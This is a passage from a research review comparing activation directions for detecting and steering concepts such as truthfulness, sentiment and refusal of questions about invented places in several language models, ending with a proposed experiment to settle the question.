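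With matched texts, the sentiment gain vanishes in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen, and the directions at λ = τ become poor at steering. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from estimating Δ on full reviews, where it may pick up confounds or other differences that don't matter at the end of the steering prompt. But the control also gave the estimators much less text, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, and the experiment can't separate the effect of matching the texts from the effect of having less text.

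Truthfulness in Gemma gave the opposite result. Without the instruction, the effect of Δ fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and a direction near the best detector steered 30% better than Δ. The best steering directions were still closer to Δ (3τ to 10τ) than the best detectors were (0.3τ to τ). This order held in all six cases, but the size and even the sign of the advantage over Δ changed.

### Other layers, methods and models

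The order also held across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. By their criterion, directions closer to Δ steered better in 59 of them, although the ranges overlapped in four. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where Δ didn't steer truthfulness at all.

A layer that is good for detection can be almost useless for steering. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness detector had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the steering effect of Δ fell from 0.455 nats at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28. By layer 28 the model's answer is presumably mostly determined, but the information about truth is still readable.

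For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat Δ at every layer where Δ had an effect. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction beat Δ only at some layers, but at layer 20 of Qwen its effect was more than twice as large. Because this sweep used the original texts, the mismatch may again explain part of the sentiment result.

As another check, the experimenters steered by rotation, turning the activation towards the direction while keeping its length, instead of adding a vector. In the four cases where rotation could reach the side-effect limit, the best λ for steering was between 3τ and 32τ, still above the best λ for detection. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction now beat Δ by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. The intermediate directions had an advantage in this comparison, because the method adjusts the rotation to each text and, with these directions, turned activations further on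 the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to set the limit.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to the two models' activations on neutral text. They transferred steering vectors with the map itself and detection vectors with the transpose of the reverse map, as in a change of coordinates. Transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the target model's own detector achieved. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the detectors kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC is compressed near 1. On the d′ scale, which avoids this compression, detectors kept 65% to 79%, the larger share in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, so we can't tell how much of the steering loss reflects a difference between the models.

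A control in the same experiment gives stronger evidence that reading and adding need different vectors. Gemma's mean difference steered LLaMA and Qwen 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences when it was transferred by the rule for added vectors, but only −13% to 7% as strongly when it was transferred by the rule for reading vectors.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

The test on a third concept is closer to ordinary use because it measures the answers that models generate. Sadeghi and Becker asked models 4,000 trivia questions and allowed them to answer "I don't know". They estimated directions that separate questions a model failed in all six attempts from questions it answered correctly at least once. They then steered along these directions and counted how many uncertain errors (wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again) changed to "I don't know".

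| Direction | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Best detector | 32 points | 28 points | 18 points |
| Random | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |

The best detector steers clearly worse in LLaMA but about as well in the other two models. One reason may be that the labels largely record the behaviour the experimenters wanted to produce, since the model had already said "I don't know" to between 68% and 92% of the failed questions. The detectors for this concept also used larger values of λ, up to 32τ, so they were already closer to Δ.

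### Knowing and refusing

When the labels describe something other than the behaviour, even the mean difference can steer the wrong way. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. The mean difference between the two sets of activations separated them perfectly. Adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, when it should have made the model treat a place as invented and decline to answer.

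The experimenters built a refusal direction from the output vectors of words that typically begin a refusal, minus those of words that begin an answer. Its cosine with Δ was −0.06, so the difference in activations when a place is invented doesn't point towards refusing in this model. Near the last layer, questions about invented places scored lower on the refusal direction than questions about real ones. Belrose's guarantee for the mean difference covers only scores that are higher on average for examples with the concept, so it doesn't apply here.

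For output format, however, one direction could both detect and steer. The same model normally wraps JSON data in the marks that set off a block of code. The experimenters subtracted the output vector for the code mark from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated wrapped from unwrapped replies, and adding it removed the wrapping from every reply tested. But a mean difference estimated from wrapped and unwrapped examples was nearly perpendicular to this direction, so the result doesn't show that any estimator in this comparison would find it.

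Galeone and colleagues also rotated a hand-built detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. Refusals of questions with subtle inventions, such as fictional treaties, rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused 1 of 55 real questions. This test did not include the unrotated direction, which had produced 85% refusals on an easier set of 20 questions, against 90% for the rotated one. The cosine between the detection and refusal directions also did not predict steerability. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested, yet Llama refused all questions about invented places by default, while Gemma usually made up an answer.

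### Separability as a forecast

We might still be able to use detection performance to predict which concepts we can steer, even if we can't use it to choose a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B. Depending on the behaviour, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on between 3% and 50% of the test questions. Steering worked better when the two classes were further apart along Δ, as measured by d′, and when the differences within matched pairs pointed in similar directions.

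Separation along the LDA direction was less informative, since it did not correlate significantly with separation along Δ. LDA separated the classes without overlap even for behaviours that hardly responded to steering. But this separation was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to fit LDA, in 4,096 dimensions, so it is weak evidence of how well LDA would detect those behaviours in new texts.

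In some models, d′ along Δ also fails to predict steering reliably. In Gemma-3-12B, Δ barely detected truthfulness but still steered it. A low d′ seems to predict weak steering when examples of the concept are inconsistent with one another, but not when the low d′ comes from high-variance directions that the model ignores.

The same experiments suggest that a behaviour can have more than one good steering vector. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but on average they steered about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

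### How far the evidence goes

The most consistent result is that the best directions for steering are nearer to Δ than the best directions for detection. This agrees with the early work on truthfulness, and Sadeghi and Becker cite a unified analysis of steering methods by Im and Li (2025) that also favours the mean difference. The penalty experiments in CausalGym fit too, because the most effective probes were heavily regularized.

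The strongest reason for doubt is the measure of side effects. It covers only the next token after neutral sentences, not long replies or other abilities the push might damage. A different measure would change the matrix B in the formula above, and possibly the best direction. The limit on side effects was also very low. In LLaMA, steering for truthfulness raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one by a factor of about 1.4. Sadeghi and Becker tested limits from a quarter of this one to four times as high, and still found the best steering directions at 3τ or beyond. But pushes strong enough to change the subject of a reply, as in AxBench, may be well outside the range where effects grow in proportion to strength.

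The full comparison also covers only two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. The 60 combinations in the layer sweep are not 60 independent tests. Both effects are changes in likelihood, which needn't change what the model writes. On generated answers, the gap between detector and mean difference was clear in only one of three models. Xenos and colleagues' covariance filter improved on Δ in generated text, but they didn't test w_λ.

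Every direction in the family comes from Δ̂ and Σ̂. The experiments show that no member of this family is best at both detection and steering, which leaves open whether some other vector would be. DAS and ReFT-r1 learn from the model's output, and in its own benchmark each had a much larger effect on behaviour than the mean difference.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use several dozen concepts of different kinds, including topics, styles, truthfulness and refusal. It would use matched pairs of texts, and the same kind of text for detection and steering. For each concept, it would compare Δ, w_λ over the full range of λ, a tuned logistic probe, and a mean difference limited to a few SAE units. It would also compare two vectors trained on the model's output, one rewarded only for steering and the other for both steering and detection.

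Blind raters would score the generated replies for the concept, relevance and fluency. The experimenters would compare directions at several strengths and at equal side effects, measured in at least two ways, such as KL divergence on neutral text and accuracy on unrelated questions. They would choose λ and the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

If the jointly trained vector detects as well as the best w_λ and steers as well as the vector trained only to steer, then one direction can serve both purposes, and the split found so far is a limitation of the estimators. If it can do better at one task only by doing much worse at the other, the split is a property of the model. The vector trained only to steer also provides a ceiling for steering performance. If the best w_λ comes close to it, labelled activations contain nearly all the information needed for steering,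 and the remaining problem is choosing λ. If w_λ falls far short for most concepts, whether the method learns from the model's behaviour matters more for steering than the choice between LDA and the mean difference.
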